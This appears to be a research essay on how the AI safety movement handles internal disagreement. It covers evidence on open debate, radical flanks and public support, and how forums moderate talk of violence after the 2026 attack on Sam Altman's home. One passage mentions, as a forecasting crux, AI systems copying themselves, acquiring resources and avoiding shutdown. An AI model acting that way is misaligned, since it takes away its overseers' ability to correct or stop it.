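A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Three researchers each try a new method five times. They know that the old method works 50% of the time, but not that the new one works 60% of the time. They give up on the new method if it has worked in fewer than half of the trials they know about.

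If the three share their results, they judge the better method on 15 trials, and there is a 21% chance that bad luck leads them all to give it up. Nobody then collects the evidence that would show their mistake. If each looks only at her own five trials, she has a 32% chance of giving it up, but the chance that all three do is only 3%, so someone will nearly always still be using it.

Keeping the researchers from sharing results would also do harm. There is a 68% chance that at least one of the three will give up the better method, and if she never hears from the others, she won't come back to it. The researchers would do better to share everything and agree that one of them will keep testing the new method whatever the early results. They would then all learn from 15 trials, and a run of bad luck could no longer end the work. The continued testing protects them, and they can arrange it without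 restricting discussion.

The danger of free communication is also limited to hard questions, where the options are about equally good and there is little early evidence. If the new method worked 80% of the time, the chance that shared results would lead all three to abandon it would be only 0.4%. More trials would lower the risk too.

The movement has little evidence to go on. After California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, Soares and one of his friends drew opposite lessons. Their disagreement made it less likely that the whole movement would decide ambitious laws were hopeless and stop proposing them. Similarly, a funder who expects a treaty campaign to fail could pay for a small one as insurance against being wrong. The funder could do this without stopping anyone from criticising the campaign, but it would be a bad bargain if the campaign seriously damaged the strategy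 the funder prefers.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

None of these experiments was about AI, but in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a longer exercise on the danger from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the exercise, for which they recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

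Participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. They read background material, argued on a private forum and met an opponent for a video call every two weeks. Opponents had to summarise each other's views before looking for the source of their disagreement. Moderators stepped in when a discussion became combative. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

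Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. By the end, members of each group could list the other side's best arguments much as that side did, although some still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. A 2022 tournament had also failed to bring the views of experts and superforecasters closer together, and its critics blamed a lack of serious engagement. Participants in the 2023 project engaged far more, but the outcome was almost the same.

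Participants did learn where they disagreed. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether, by 2030, independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Much of the disagreement came from broader assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the worried group pointed out that other species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

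The groups were also closer than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a lasting fall in human wellbeing. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance. Debate barely changed the probabilities, but it showed that some people who disagree about them can still support the same law.

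The exercise had only 22 participants, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed strongly. Undecided people might have changed their views more. The participants also debated the size of the danger, not whether a treaty or safety research is the better response. And since nobody will know the answer for decades, we can't tell from their failure to converge which group, if either, should have changed its mind.

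### A movement with little feedback

In the hidden-profile experiment, the researchers knew who the best pilot was, so they could tell whether a group had chosen correctly. Nobody can check the movement's choices in that way. Nobody would be left to evaluate them if humanity died out, and even survival wouldn't show that they were right. If the movement backed a treaty and humanity survived, the treaty may have helped, or the danger may have been smaller than people thought.

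Criticism is more valuable when there is little other feedback. A company that ignores its critics can still learn from falling sales, but the movement may have only its critics to tell it that a strategy is failing. Without other feedback, though, critics can seldom prove their case, so an argument can continue for years without anyone having to concede. The disagreeing students took 70% longer to choose a pilot, or about ten more minutes. If disagreement slowed the movement's decisions by a similar proportion, it could miss a session of Congress.

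The students also argued in private, before they made a decision. Their results support a leader who invites objections while a plan can still change. They don't show that it helps to keep objecting after the group has decided, or to object in public.

Members of the movement can create some of the feedback they lack. Before a campaign begins, its supporters and critics could each write down what they expect to happen by a certain date, such as how many senators will sponsor a bill or whether a company will keep a promise to delay a model. If a critic predicts that talk of extinction will frighten off every sponsor, and a leader predicts ten sponsors, the outcome could prove either of them wrong. It wouldn't show whether the bill makes extinction less likely, but people would have a better idea of whose judgement to trust the next time the two disagree.

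## Whether visible disagreement costs a movement support

Even if open argument improves the movement's plans, it could put off the voters and legislators whose support those plans need.

Research on other movements suggests that not all kinds of visible disagreement affect support in the same way. A voter might hear that an expert doesn't think AI will cause extinction, that a campaigner who fears extinction considers a treaty the wrong remedy, or that activists blockaded an office while more cautious groups were lobbying Congress.

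### When experts disagree about the facts

The best evidence for restraint concerns disagreement about facts. In an experiment reported in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) gave 1,000 Americans different accounts of how far scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Hearing that even a small minority of scientists were sceptical made people doubt that the problem existed and lowered their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, probably because they assumed that nearly all scientists agreed. They concluded that a stronger consensus wouldn't win more support unless almost no scientists voiced doubts.

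Later research on climate change fits this badly. In six European countries, people's estimates of how many climate scientists accept that humans are changing the climate ranged from 65% in Britain to 71% in Ireland, so they were not assuming near-unanimity. The true figure is about 97%. Telling more than 10,000 people in 27 countries about the consensus made their estimates much more accurate. But it raised their belief in climate change and their worry about it by at most a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and it did not directly raise their support for public action.

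Climate change may be a special case. Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011) report in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions about scientific agreement* that organised opponents of climate legislation had worked to convince Americans that climate scientists widely disagree. People who have heard this for years may not change their minds after one message about consensus. Voters who have heard less about extinction from AI might respond more like Aklin and Urpelainen's participants and lose confidence as soon as they learn that some experts doubt the danger.

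If visible disagreement reduces support for the movement, its leaders can't solve that problem by restricting debate. Most of the AI experts who doubt the danger work outside the movement and have no reason to do what its leaders ask. Even if a leader persuaded every safety researcher to stop arguing about probabilities, voters would still hear from professors who dismiss the danger as science fiction.

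Members who argue about the probability of extinction also agree on more than the scientists in the experiment did. A researcher who puts the chance at 20% instead of 98% still believes the problem exists, although voters may miss this, as Soares feared.

### When allies disagree about strategy

The best-known comparison of united and divided movements is a 1975 study by the sociologist William Gamson. He examined 53 protest groups from a 150-year period and found that those that split into factions failed more often. He concluded that "the sorry reputation of factionalism is a deserved one."

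But Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) point out in *Infighting and Insurrection* that Gamson counted only formal schisms. He would have counted a group as undivided even if its members had quarrelled for a decade without leaving. Gamson also thought that few groups escape internal division, so many of the groups he counted as undivided must have had serious arguments. His comparison is therefore evidence about groups that broke apart, but little evidence about groups that only argued.

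A movement organisation can survive even a formal split. The National Organization for Women, an American feminist group, had two in its early years. Conservative members from Ohio walked out when it decided to support abortion rights, and some later founded a separate league for women who wanted to avoid such polarising subjects. Many members with union ties left when it backed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have overturned laws protecting women at work. One participant wondered whether anyone would be left, but the organisation survived.

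Other researchers have studied disputes short of a split. Doug McAdam blamed infighting for draining American civil rights groups of unity and energy and keeping them from working together. In a 1993 study of the nuclear disarmament movement, Robert Benford found more mixed effects. Disputes used up some groups' resources but spurred other groups into action. Some disputes caused splits, while others brought members closer together. They also helped the movement divide up its work, with different groups making different arguments. But the most radical and most moderate groups had the worst conflicts, and these groups eventually collapsed when they couldn't resolve them.

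It is hard to tell from such histories whether quarrels cause failure. Kelsy Kretschmer gives several reasons for doubt in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* (2025). When a movement is popular, members who fall out with their leaders can find enough money and recruits to start a new group, and the old group usually carries on, so outsiders hardly notice. People in a shrinking movement look for someone to blame, and old quarrels attract attention. In the British anti-nuclear movement, for instance, activists had disagreed about policy and strategy from the start, but these disagreements became much more visible once the movement declined.

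Bitter disagreement can also begin after a movement has started to fail. Students for a Democratic Society, a leading group in the American campaign against the Vietnam War, was already losing its chance to influence policy when some members became more willing to use violence. This led to a bitter dispute with other members, who objected that throwing rocks and bottles at police officers would alienate the public.

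Success can also leave a movement smaller and more divided. After it wins what it wanted, people who cared only about that goal leave, and those who remain often discover that they want different things next. An observer may then think that the quarrels drove people away.

Infighting has probably harmed some movements. During the 1980s, moderates in the American campaign for a nuclear freeze lobbied politely for gradual cuts in weapons spending. Radicals broke into secure sites, poured their own blood on weapons and hit them with hammers. As the two camps fought for control, they came to distrust each other and the campaign stalled. Nobody knows how much a united campaign would have achieved, but it would at least have saved the effort that went into the fight.

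The research conflicts on how leaders can prevent splits. Gamson found that centralised groups with a clear hierarchy were the best at avoiding them. The Clamshell Alliance, a decentralised group that opposed nuclear power, collapsed largely because it had no good way to handle disagreement. But sociologists in the 1960s found that organisations which demanded strict loyalty to their principles and leaders produced many breakaway factions, while those that let members hold their own opinions and belong to other groups seldom split.

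Both findings could be right, because a group can have a clear procedure for making decisions without requiring every member to agree with the results. PauseAI could let its leaders choose the date of a march and still let any member say that the march is a waste of time. A leader who demanded loyalty from the whole AI safety movement would risk creating breakaway factions without gaining the advantages of central control.

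Another limitation is that these histories mostly record whether groups survived or got what they wanted, not whether visible disagreement lost them support. A split can ruin a group by dividing its staff and donors even if no voter ever hears about it. A leader who wants to prevent that damage should worry about how members treat each other in private as well as in public.

### What radical groups do to moderate ones

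A movement's radical groups can change what the public thinks of its moderates even if neither criticises the other. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. It is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if they make the whole movement look bad.

Herbert Haines introduced the idea in 1984 after studying donations to American civil rights organisations. He argued that the rise of more radical black organisations led white donors to give more to moderate ones, such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. But it is hard to tell from such records whether radicals caused the increase, because sometimes the moderates gain support first and their frustrated rivals then turn to radical tactics to get attention.

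Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this difficulty by inventing the groups. In their first experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group and then about a second, moderate one. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches and classes, while others read that it blocked traffic and covered meat trucks with blood and entrails, and that some of its activists advocated violence. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, used climate groups. The radical version of the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Within each experiment, all participants read the same description of the moderate group.

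| What participants rated | After reading about peaceful tactics | After reading about radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| Support for the first animal rights group itself (7-point scale) | 3.94 | 2.99 |

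In both experiments, support for the moderate group rose by about a seventh of a standard deviation, a small effect. The group that used radical tactics lost much more support by doing so than the moderate group gained. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly.

The likely explanation is that the moderates' tactics seemed milder beside the radicals', so readers identified with the moderates more. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues also found that identification with activists drove public support. Their paper, *The Radical Flank*, reports two experiments that used fake newspaper articles about peaceful, violent and mixed movements.

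The radical group's demands made almost no difference to the moderate climate group's popularity. The moderate group was no more popular when the radical group demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year than when it wanted to phase them out of cars and heating over 15 years. Yudkowsky and Soares have a radical demand, a worldwide halt, but pursue it with books and interviews, so the experiments give no reason to expect that their demand will make a law on safety testing look modest or its supporters look mad. Stop AI's civil disobedience is closer to the tactics Simpson and colleagues tested, though much milder than throwing stones.

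The conditions also favoured the moderates, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast obvious. Outside the study, someone who hears about a blockade in March and a lobbying campaign in June may remember only that AI campaigners are a nuisance.

A survey of a real campaign found a similar but weaker pattern. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week climbing the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab, a research organisation, had the same 1,415 people surveyed before and after. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise tended to be larger among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

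The radicals' actions can explain only part of this rise. Each extra point of awareness was associated with a gain of about 0.09 points in support for Friends of the Earth, but average awareness rose by just 0.21 points. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. A United Nations climate conference took place during the same fortnight and may explain some of the rest.

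People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. If anything, they became slightly less supportive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. There was also weak evidence that sympathetic people became more supportive and unsympathetic people less.

Over a longer period, Just Stop Oil still seems not to have turned the public against climate policy. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) reached this conclusion in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* from three years of press coverage and opinion surveys, but they were less sure about the group's effect on support for the climate movement. The group got far more coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but newspapers mostly wrote about disruption and crime. The Daily Mail called the group's members "eco-zealots" in about a third of the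 articles that mentioned them.

Two other studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, suggest the same thing. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), disruptive protests can turn people against the activists involved, but the researchers found no evidence that these protests reduce support for the wider movement.

### Whether moderates should speak up

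These results count against a rule that forbids activists to criticise each other in public. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to benefit more if they openly distance themselves from the radicals. They also warn that the benefit could disappear, or turn into a loss, if opponents convince the public that the two groups are the same. The British government and right-leaning newspapers, for example, tried to connect Just Stop Oil with the Labour Party. Under the St Paul Principles, a moderate group in that position could say that it hadn't organised the blockade, but not that the blockade was wrong.

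However, the moderate groups in the experiments gained support without mentioning the radicals at all, so the extra benefit of speaking up is still a guess. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a January 2026 summary of research on protest, suggests instead that both kinds of group may benefit from stressing the grievances they share, because the radicals attract attention that the moderates can use.

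A moderate can follow both pieces of advice by telling a reporter that Stop AI's members are right to fear extinction and that her own group doesn't block doors. Soares asked something similar of his reviewers.

Leaders shouldn't expect much from it, though. In these studies, radical tactics made moderate groups a little more popular but did not increase support for the policies those groups wanted. Greater popularity may help a safety organisation raise money or get a meeting with a senator, but it doesn't mean the senator's constituents want a treaty.

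The evidence also concerns criticism of tactics rather than policy proposals, so it doesn't show whether a moderate who attacked an ally's treaty proposal on television would help or harm the movement.

### The quarrel over the pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but a very public quarrel followed. Some of the angriest critics were AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers. They objected that the letter concentrated on speculative dangers and ignored the damage AI companies were already doing.

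*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (Thorburn et al., 2023) lists older complaints that AI ethics and AI safety researchers had about each other. Ethics researchers said that people worried about extinction took most of the money and attention and treated everyone else's work as unimportant. Some had lost their jobs for raising concerns at companies that now paid generously for safety research. Safety researchers complained that critics called them alarmists or compared them to a religious sect instead of answering their arguments. Some critics traced the concern about extinction to racism or eugenics. When safety researchers went to ethics conferences and bluntly asked people why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI, their hosts felt interrogated.

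The dispute was based on a disagreement about facts. Safety researchers thought that AI might escape human control, while ethics researchers thought the chance was negligible. But both groups distrusted the AI companies and worried about competition among those companies, so they could have supported some of the same laws.

Thorburn and his co-authors feared that the quarrel would weaken society's response to AI, as they thought division had weakened the responses to climate change and Covid-19. The following year, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas wrote in *Views on AI Aren’t Binary* that the supposed conflict between the two camps still affected how far people could trust each other and work together. This is plausible, but they argued from experience and analogy and did not measure the effect on public support.

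Support does not seem to have collapsed after the quarrel. Seven months after the letter, President Biden signed his executive order on AI. In Britain, the share of people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's next survey, as Transformer reported. The figure might have risen further without the quarrel. Most respondents had probably never heard of it, and regulation would reassure many of them for reasons unrelated to extinction.

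The movement's leaders couldn't have prevented the quarrel by restricting debate, because most of the ethics researchers weren't members. But they could have asked their own side to behave better, since some safety advocates had called the ethics researchers' concerns dumb and others had gloated about the press attention their own ideas were getting. Bristow and colleagues recommend that people in each camp say so when they agree with the other. For example, a safety researcher who publicly backed a rule against discriminatory hiring software would be hard to dismiss as someone who cares only about extinction.

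Opponents could exploit such quarrels. Governments have gone further against some movements, infiltrating protest groups, planting hostile stories about them in the press and discrediting their leaders. The AI safety movement's opponents are well funded. In August 2025, investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose those who don't. Its staff could quote one safety researcher who calls another's treaty naive, but quoting an AI professor who thinks there is no danger at all would probably serve them better, and discipline within the movement couldn't prevent that.

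### An experiment on the movement's own disputes

None of these studies measured what voters think when people who fear extinction from AI disagree about how to prevent it. Researchers could find out by adapting the method that Simpson and colleagues used.

Every participant would read a short news article in which a safety researcher argues for a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence. The article would have one of six endings, chosen at random for each participant.

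| Ending | What readers learn |
|---|---|
| Agreement | A second safety researcher supports the treaty |
| Doubt about the danger | The second researcher thinks extinction is very unlikely |
| Doubt about the treaty | She fears extinction but thinks a treaty would fail, and prefers a law on safety testing |
| Hidden doubt | She has the same doubt about the treaty, but kept quiet at a campaign leader's request until a reporter found out |
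| Blockade ignored | Activists have blockaded an AI company, and the treaty's supporter doesn't comment |
| Blockade criticised | The treaty's supporter says that the activists are right about the danger but wrong to block the door |

Afterwards, participants would rate how serious the danger is, how much they support the treaty and the testing law, and how honest the people in the article seem. The question about the testing law matters because a critic who turns some readers against a treaty may win them over to another safeguard. The researchers should ask the same questions again a few weeks later, when readers may remember only that people argued, and not who said what.

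The experiment would need about 800 people for each ending, or 4,800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one radical tactics had on support for moderate groups. A smaller experiment might miss a real effect and wrongly reassure people who like arguing in public.

The ending with the hidden doubt would be the most useful to a leader, because critics she asks to keep quiet will still disagree, and somebody may reveal it. Suppose, using invented figures, that open disagreement about the treaty lowers support for it by 4 points, while news of a hidden disagreement lowers it by 12. Hiding the disagreement then loses less support on average only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. The experiment would replace the invented figures with real ones, but the leader would have to estimate the chance of discovery herself.

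Even a good survey would leave out the people who matter most in the short run, such as congressional aides. An aide knows more than the average voter and may already have met both researchers. She might be glad to learn what could go wrong with a treaty before her senator endorses it, or she might use the dispute as an excuse to work on something else. Campaigners could learn a little about this by asking the aides they meet which disagreements they have noticed and whether any of those disagreements changed their advice.

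## Whether discussion of violence should be banned

Someone who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone may ask why people shouldn't stop them by force. PauseAI and Stop AI reject violence, but it is less clear whether a movement should let its members discuss the question. An attack in April 2026 made the issue urgent.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It set fire to the top of the driveway gate, and security staff put the fire out. Within about an hour, a man tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, there. Nobody was hurt.

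Prosecutors allege that he carried out both attacks and had travelled from Texas to kill Altman. He faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and pleaded not guilty on 5 May, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. He also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document about the danger of AI that listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. Authorities say he had written that if he was going to advocate killing, he must lead by example, according to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*.

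His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case a "property crime, at best" and blamed an acute mental health crisis. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that there was no evidence of mental illness and that the accused understood what he believed his mission to be, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. On 8 July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not then seeking it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

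As of that July hearing, no court had decided whether he was guilty. In a bail ruling in May, a judge kept him in jail after finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public. The judge also accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill.

### What the moderators did

According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the suspect had joined the group's public chat server on Discord about two years earlier. He posted 34 messages, held no role in the group and attended none of its events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and warned him.

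In early December 2025, the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home had written, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator told him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), whose headline treats the allegation as fact. Such a message may give a moderator little evidence of violent intent, because an organiser could have used the same words to recruit people for a lawful march.

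PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but stopped when colleagues realised investigators might need them.

He had also joined Stop AI's public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says that someone gave him a firm yes and that he never posted there again. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes the group as saying this happened several months before the attack. Both groups had an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him.

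Neither group could stop him from writing elsewhere. Between January and March he published six long posts on his Substack. One of them, "A Eulogy for Man", praised a "Warrior" who is willing to kill and die for his ideas. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of a health insurance company.

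### Responsibility and reputation

Even Mill, who defended nearly all other speech, thought that speech could lose its protection if it incited violence. In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, he wrote that a newspaper should be free to claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who says so to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house.

American law sets a similar limit. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish advocacy of violence only when the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. British law is stricter, and makes it an offence to publish some statements that encourage terrorism even if nobody acts on them. Moderators of a private group can prohibit more speech than either law does, because the American constitution's protection of speech restricts only the government.

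A moderator also has a reason to be stricter than Mill. The speaker in Mill's example could see the mob, but someone who posts on a forum can't tell who will read the post, or in what state of mind. If the moderator leaves up a post that urges an attack, she gives its writer an audience and shares some responsibility for what a reader does next.

The group's reputation matters too. After the attack, several commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist. PauseAI could answer that it had warned him months earlier. If it had hosted a long discussion of whether to kill executives, opponents would have quoted the question, even if everyone had answered no.

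OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said within days that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that voicing such ideas had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to treating all critics as "doomers" who shouldn't voice their concerns, though he viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading them in full.

A ban also makes the movement's opposition to violence clear to people inside it. On X, some users called the attack justified, and one called the attacker a hero. Someone considering violence might take such praise as a sign that the movement secretly approves. He will find that harder to believe if every group he joins deletes the praise and explains why.

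### The unilateralist's curse

A further argument for a ban is that the more people hear violence discussed, the more likely it is that one of them will commit it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argued that when any one of many people can take an action alone, the person who most overrates it is likely to take it, even if nearly everyone else judges it correctly.

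Suppose that an act would be harmful, and that each of 20 people has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it justified, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. There is therefore a 64% chance that at least one of them gets it wrong. For *n* people who each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

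With 100 people, the chance that at least one makes the mistake rises to 99.4%. Even if only one reader in 10,000 would make it, an audience of 10,000 gives a 63% chance that somebody does. A larger group of good advisers does better in a vote because the majority can outweigh a few people's errors, but the majority's good judgement doesn't help when anyone can act alone.

Most people who decided an attack was justified would still not carry one out. If one in ten did, the chance of an attack from the group of 20 would fall to about 10%, which is still high for an irreversible act.

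These figures are a strong reason not to act alone, but a weaker reason not to talk. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend discussion as one remedy for the curse, because people who share their reasons may correct each other's mistakes. If discussion lowered each person's chance of error from 5% to 2%, the chance that at least one of the 20 makes the mistake would fall from 64% to 33%.

But suppose the discussion is public and 80 more people read it. With 100 readers at 2% each, the chance that at least one commits violence is 87%, which is higher than before the discussion. This assumes that the extra 80 would never have considered violence without the discussion. If they were already considering it, the discussion might have made them less likely to commit it. A private conversation with someone who has already raised the subject doesn't introduce the idea to anyone else.

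### Information hazards

Some information is dangerous whatever argument surrounds it. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Examples here include an executive's home address and instructions for making weapons. Nobody needs either to argue about whether violence is wrong, so moderators can delete them without losing anything from the debate.

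The idea applies to more than violence. A researcher who finds a way to make AI systems much more capable might reasonably keep it to herself, even if she thinks most people would use it well. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because if 20 researchers find the same method, only one has to publish it for it to become public.

Leaders could easily misuse the concept, though. A leader who calls something an information hazard often can't explain why without spreading the information, so others have to take her word for it. She might be tempted to apply the label to an argument that the treaty campaign will fail. Such an argument could embarrass the campaign or lose it votes, but it doesn't give anyone the means to hurt people. A forum could guard against this by asking a second moderator, preferably one who disagrees with the leader about strategy, to check each deletion.

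### Nobody to dissuade him

The best argument against a complete ban starts from PauseAI's own claim, made after the attack, that the alternative to organised, peaceful movements is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody urging restraint or offering them a peaceful way to act. Valerie Sizemore, a leader of Stop AI, likewise told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

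PauseAI was defending peaceful groups, not discussion of violence within them. But if isolation is dangerous, Stop AI's answer to the suspect had a drawback. He asked whether he could talk about violence, learned that he couldn't, and said nothing more, so nobody on the forum had a chance to find out why he had asked.

His case doesn't show that a conversation would have helped. He may have been looking for approval and gone elsewhere when he didn't get it. If his lawyers are right that he was psychotic, a volunteer's arguments might have made no difference. He also doesn't seem to have been completely isolated, since his lawyer told the court that he had strong support from his family and church and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. It isn't certain that he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June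 the police were trying to identify a woman who had telephoned his hotel on his behalf, in case she had helped him.

Someone trying to dissuade a potential attacker could make many arguments. Killing is wrong, and an attacker who was mistaken about extinction would have killed for nothing. If a chief executive were killed, the company would appoint another and its rivals would carry on. Governments would guard the laboratories more closely and treat peaceful campaigners as suspects. Employees who might have spoken out about safety would fear the people they had agreed with. These arguments are likely to dissuade more people than a rule against discussing violence would, since someone who thinks the world is about to end may not care about being banned from a chat server.

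Still, an open debate about violence needs someone to argue for it, and some readers may find that argument more convincing than the reply. They might, for example, cite the radical flank effect and overlook that, in studies of the effect, radical tactics did not help the policies that moderates wanted.

Research on banning online communities finds both benefits and costs. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) examined what happened after Reddit, a large discussion website, closed two hateful forums in 2015. Many of their members left the site. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

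In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. But in one, made up of supporters of Donald Trump, members' posts showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation after the move.

Both studies measured what people wrote, not whether they hurt anyone, and neither concerned AI. They suggest that a ban protects the people who remain on a forum and limits how many newcomers extremists can reach, but may make some of those who leave more extreme. Both effects matter because of the unilateralist's curse. A smaller audience makes it less likely that somebody will attack, but an attack takes only one person, who may well be among those who left.

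### Stop AI's removal of its co-founders

Stop AI had faced a harder version of this problem the year before, when its own founders, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, were the people talking about violence. Holly Elmore told Goldman that she had "kicked them out" of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. The two started Stop AI in 2024.

After the attack on Altman's home, Stop AI announced that it had removed both men in 2025. Duffy reports that its stated reason was the co-founders' "provocative statements regarding violence". Stop AI gave the same reason for both men, but the public allegations about them are very different. Reichstadter has a long record of civil disobedience, including a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, and police have arrested him at protests against OpenAI.

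Kirchner allegedly assaulted another leader of the group, Matthew Hall, during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. In November 2025, callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people, and the company told its staff to shelter inside. He disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

If the account of the assault is true, the group had good reason to remove Kirchner whatever he believed about strategy, and removing him for the assault would not restrict debate. Removing him for a provocative statement might, depending on whether he was urging violence, predicting it or asking whether it could ever be right. The public explanation is too vague to show which of these he was doing.

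Removing Kirchner let Stop AI's remaining leaders say clearly that the group was nonviolent, but it couldn't make him less dangerous, if he was dangerous. Once he was gone, they couldn't watch him or talk him out of anything. They could still have warned the police and the company, as a group should when it expels someone who has made threats.

### What a rule should cover

A moderator who wants to ban discussion of violence has to decide which posts count. Someone might urge an attack, explain why attacks are wrong, propose a blockade, or call for a treaty that governments would enforce with weapons. A carelessly written rule could treat all of these alike.

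| What the post does | Rule against advocating private violence | Rule against discussing any violence | Rule against discussing lawbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges an attack on an executive | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Argues that such an attack would be wrong | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Proposes a peaceful blockade of an office | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Proposes that states use force against a data centre that breaks a treaty | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |

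A ban on any discussion of violence would rule out the arguments that might dissuade an attacker. It would also make it hard for a group to explain its own policy. PauseAI, for example, had to discuss violence to condemn the attack.

A rule against discussing lawbreaking would end the debate about civil disobedience. Protesters who sit in a doorway and wait for the police break the law without hurting anyone. PauseAI can reasonably refuse to organise such protests. But if a forum for the whole movement banned discussion of them, nobody there could argue that Stop AI's blockades put off the public. The rule would also put a blockade in the same class as a firebombing, and someone who has already decided to break the law needs to hear that a firebombing is far worse.

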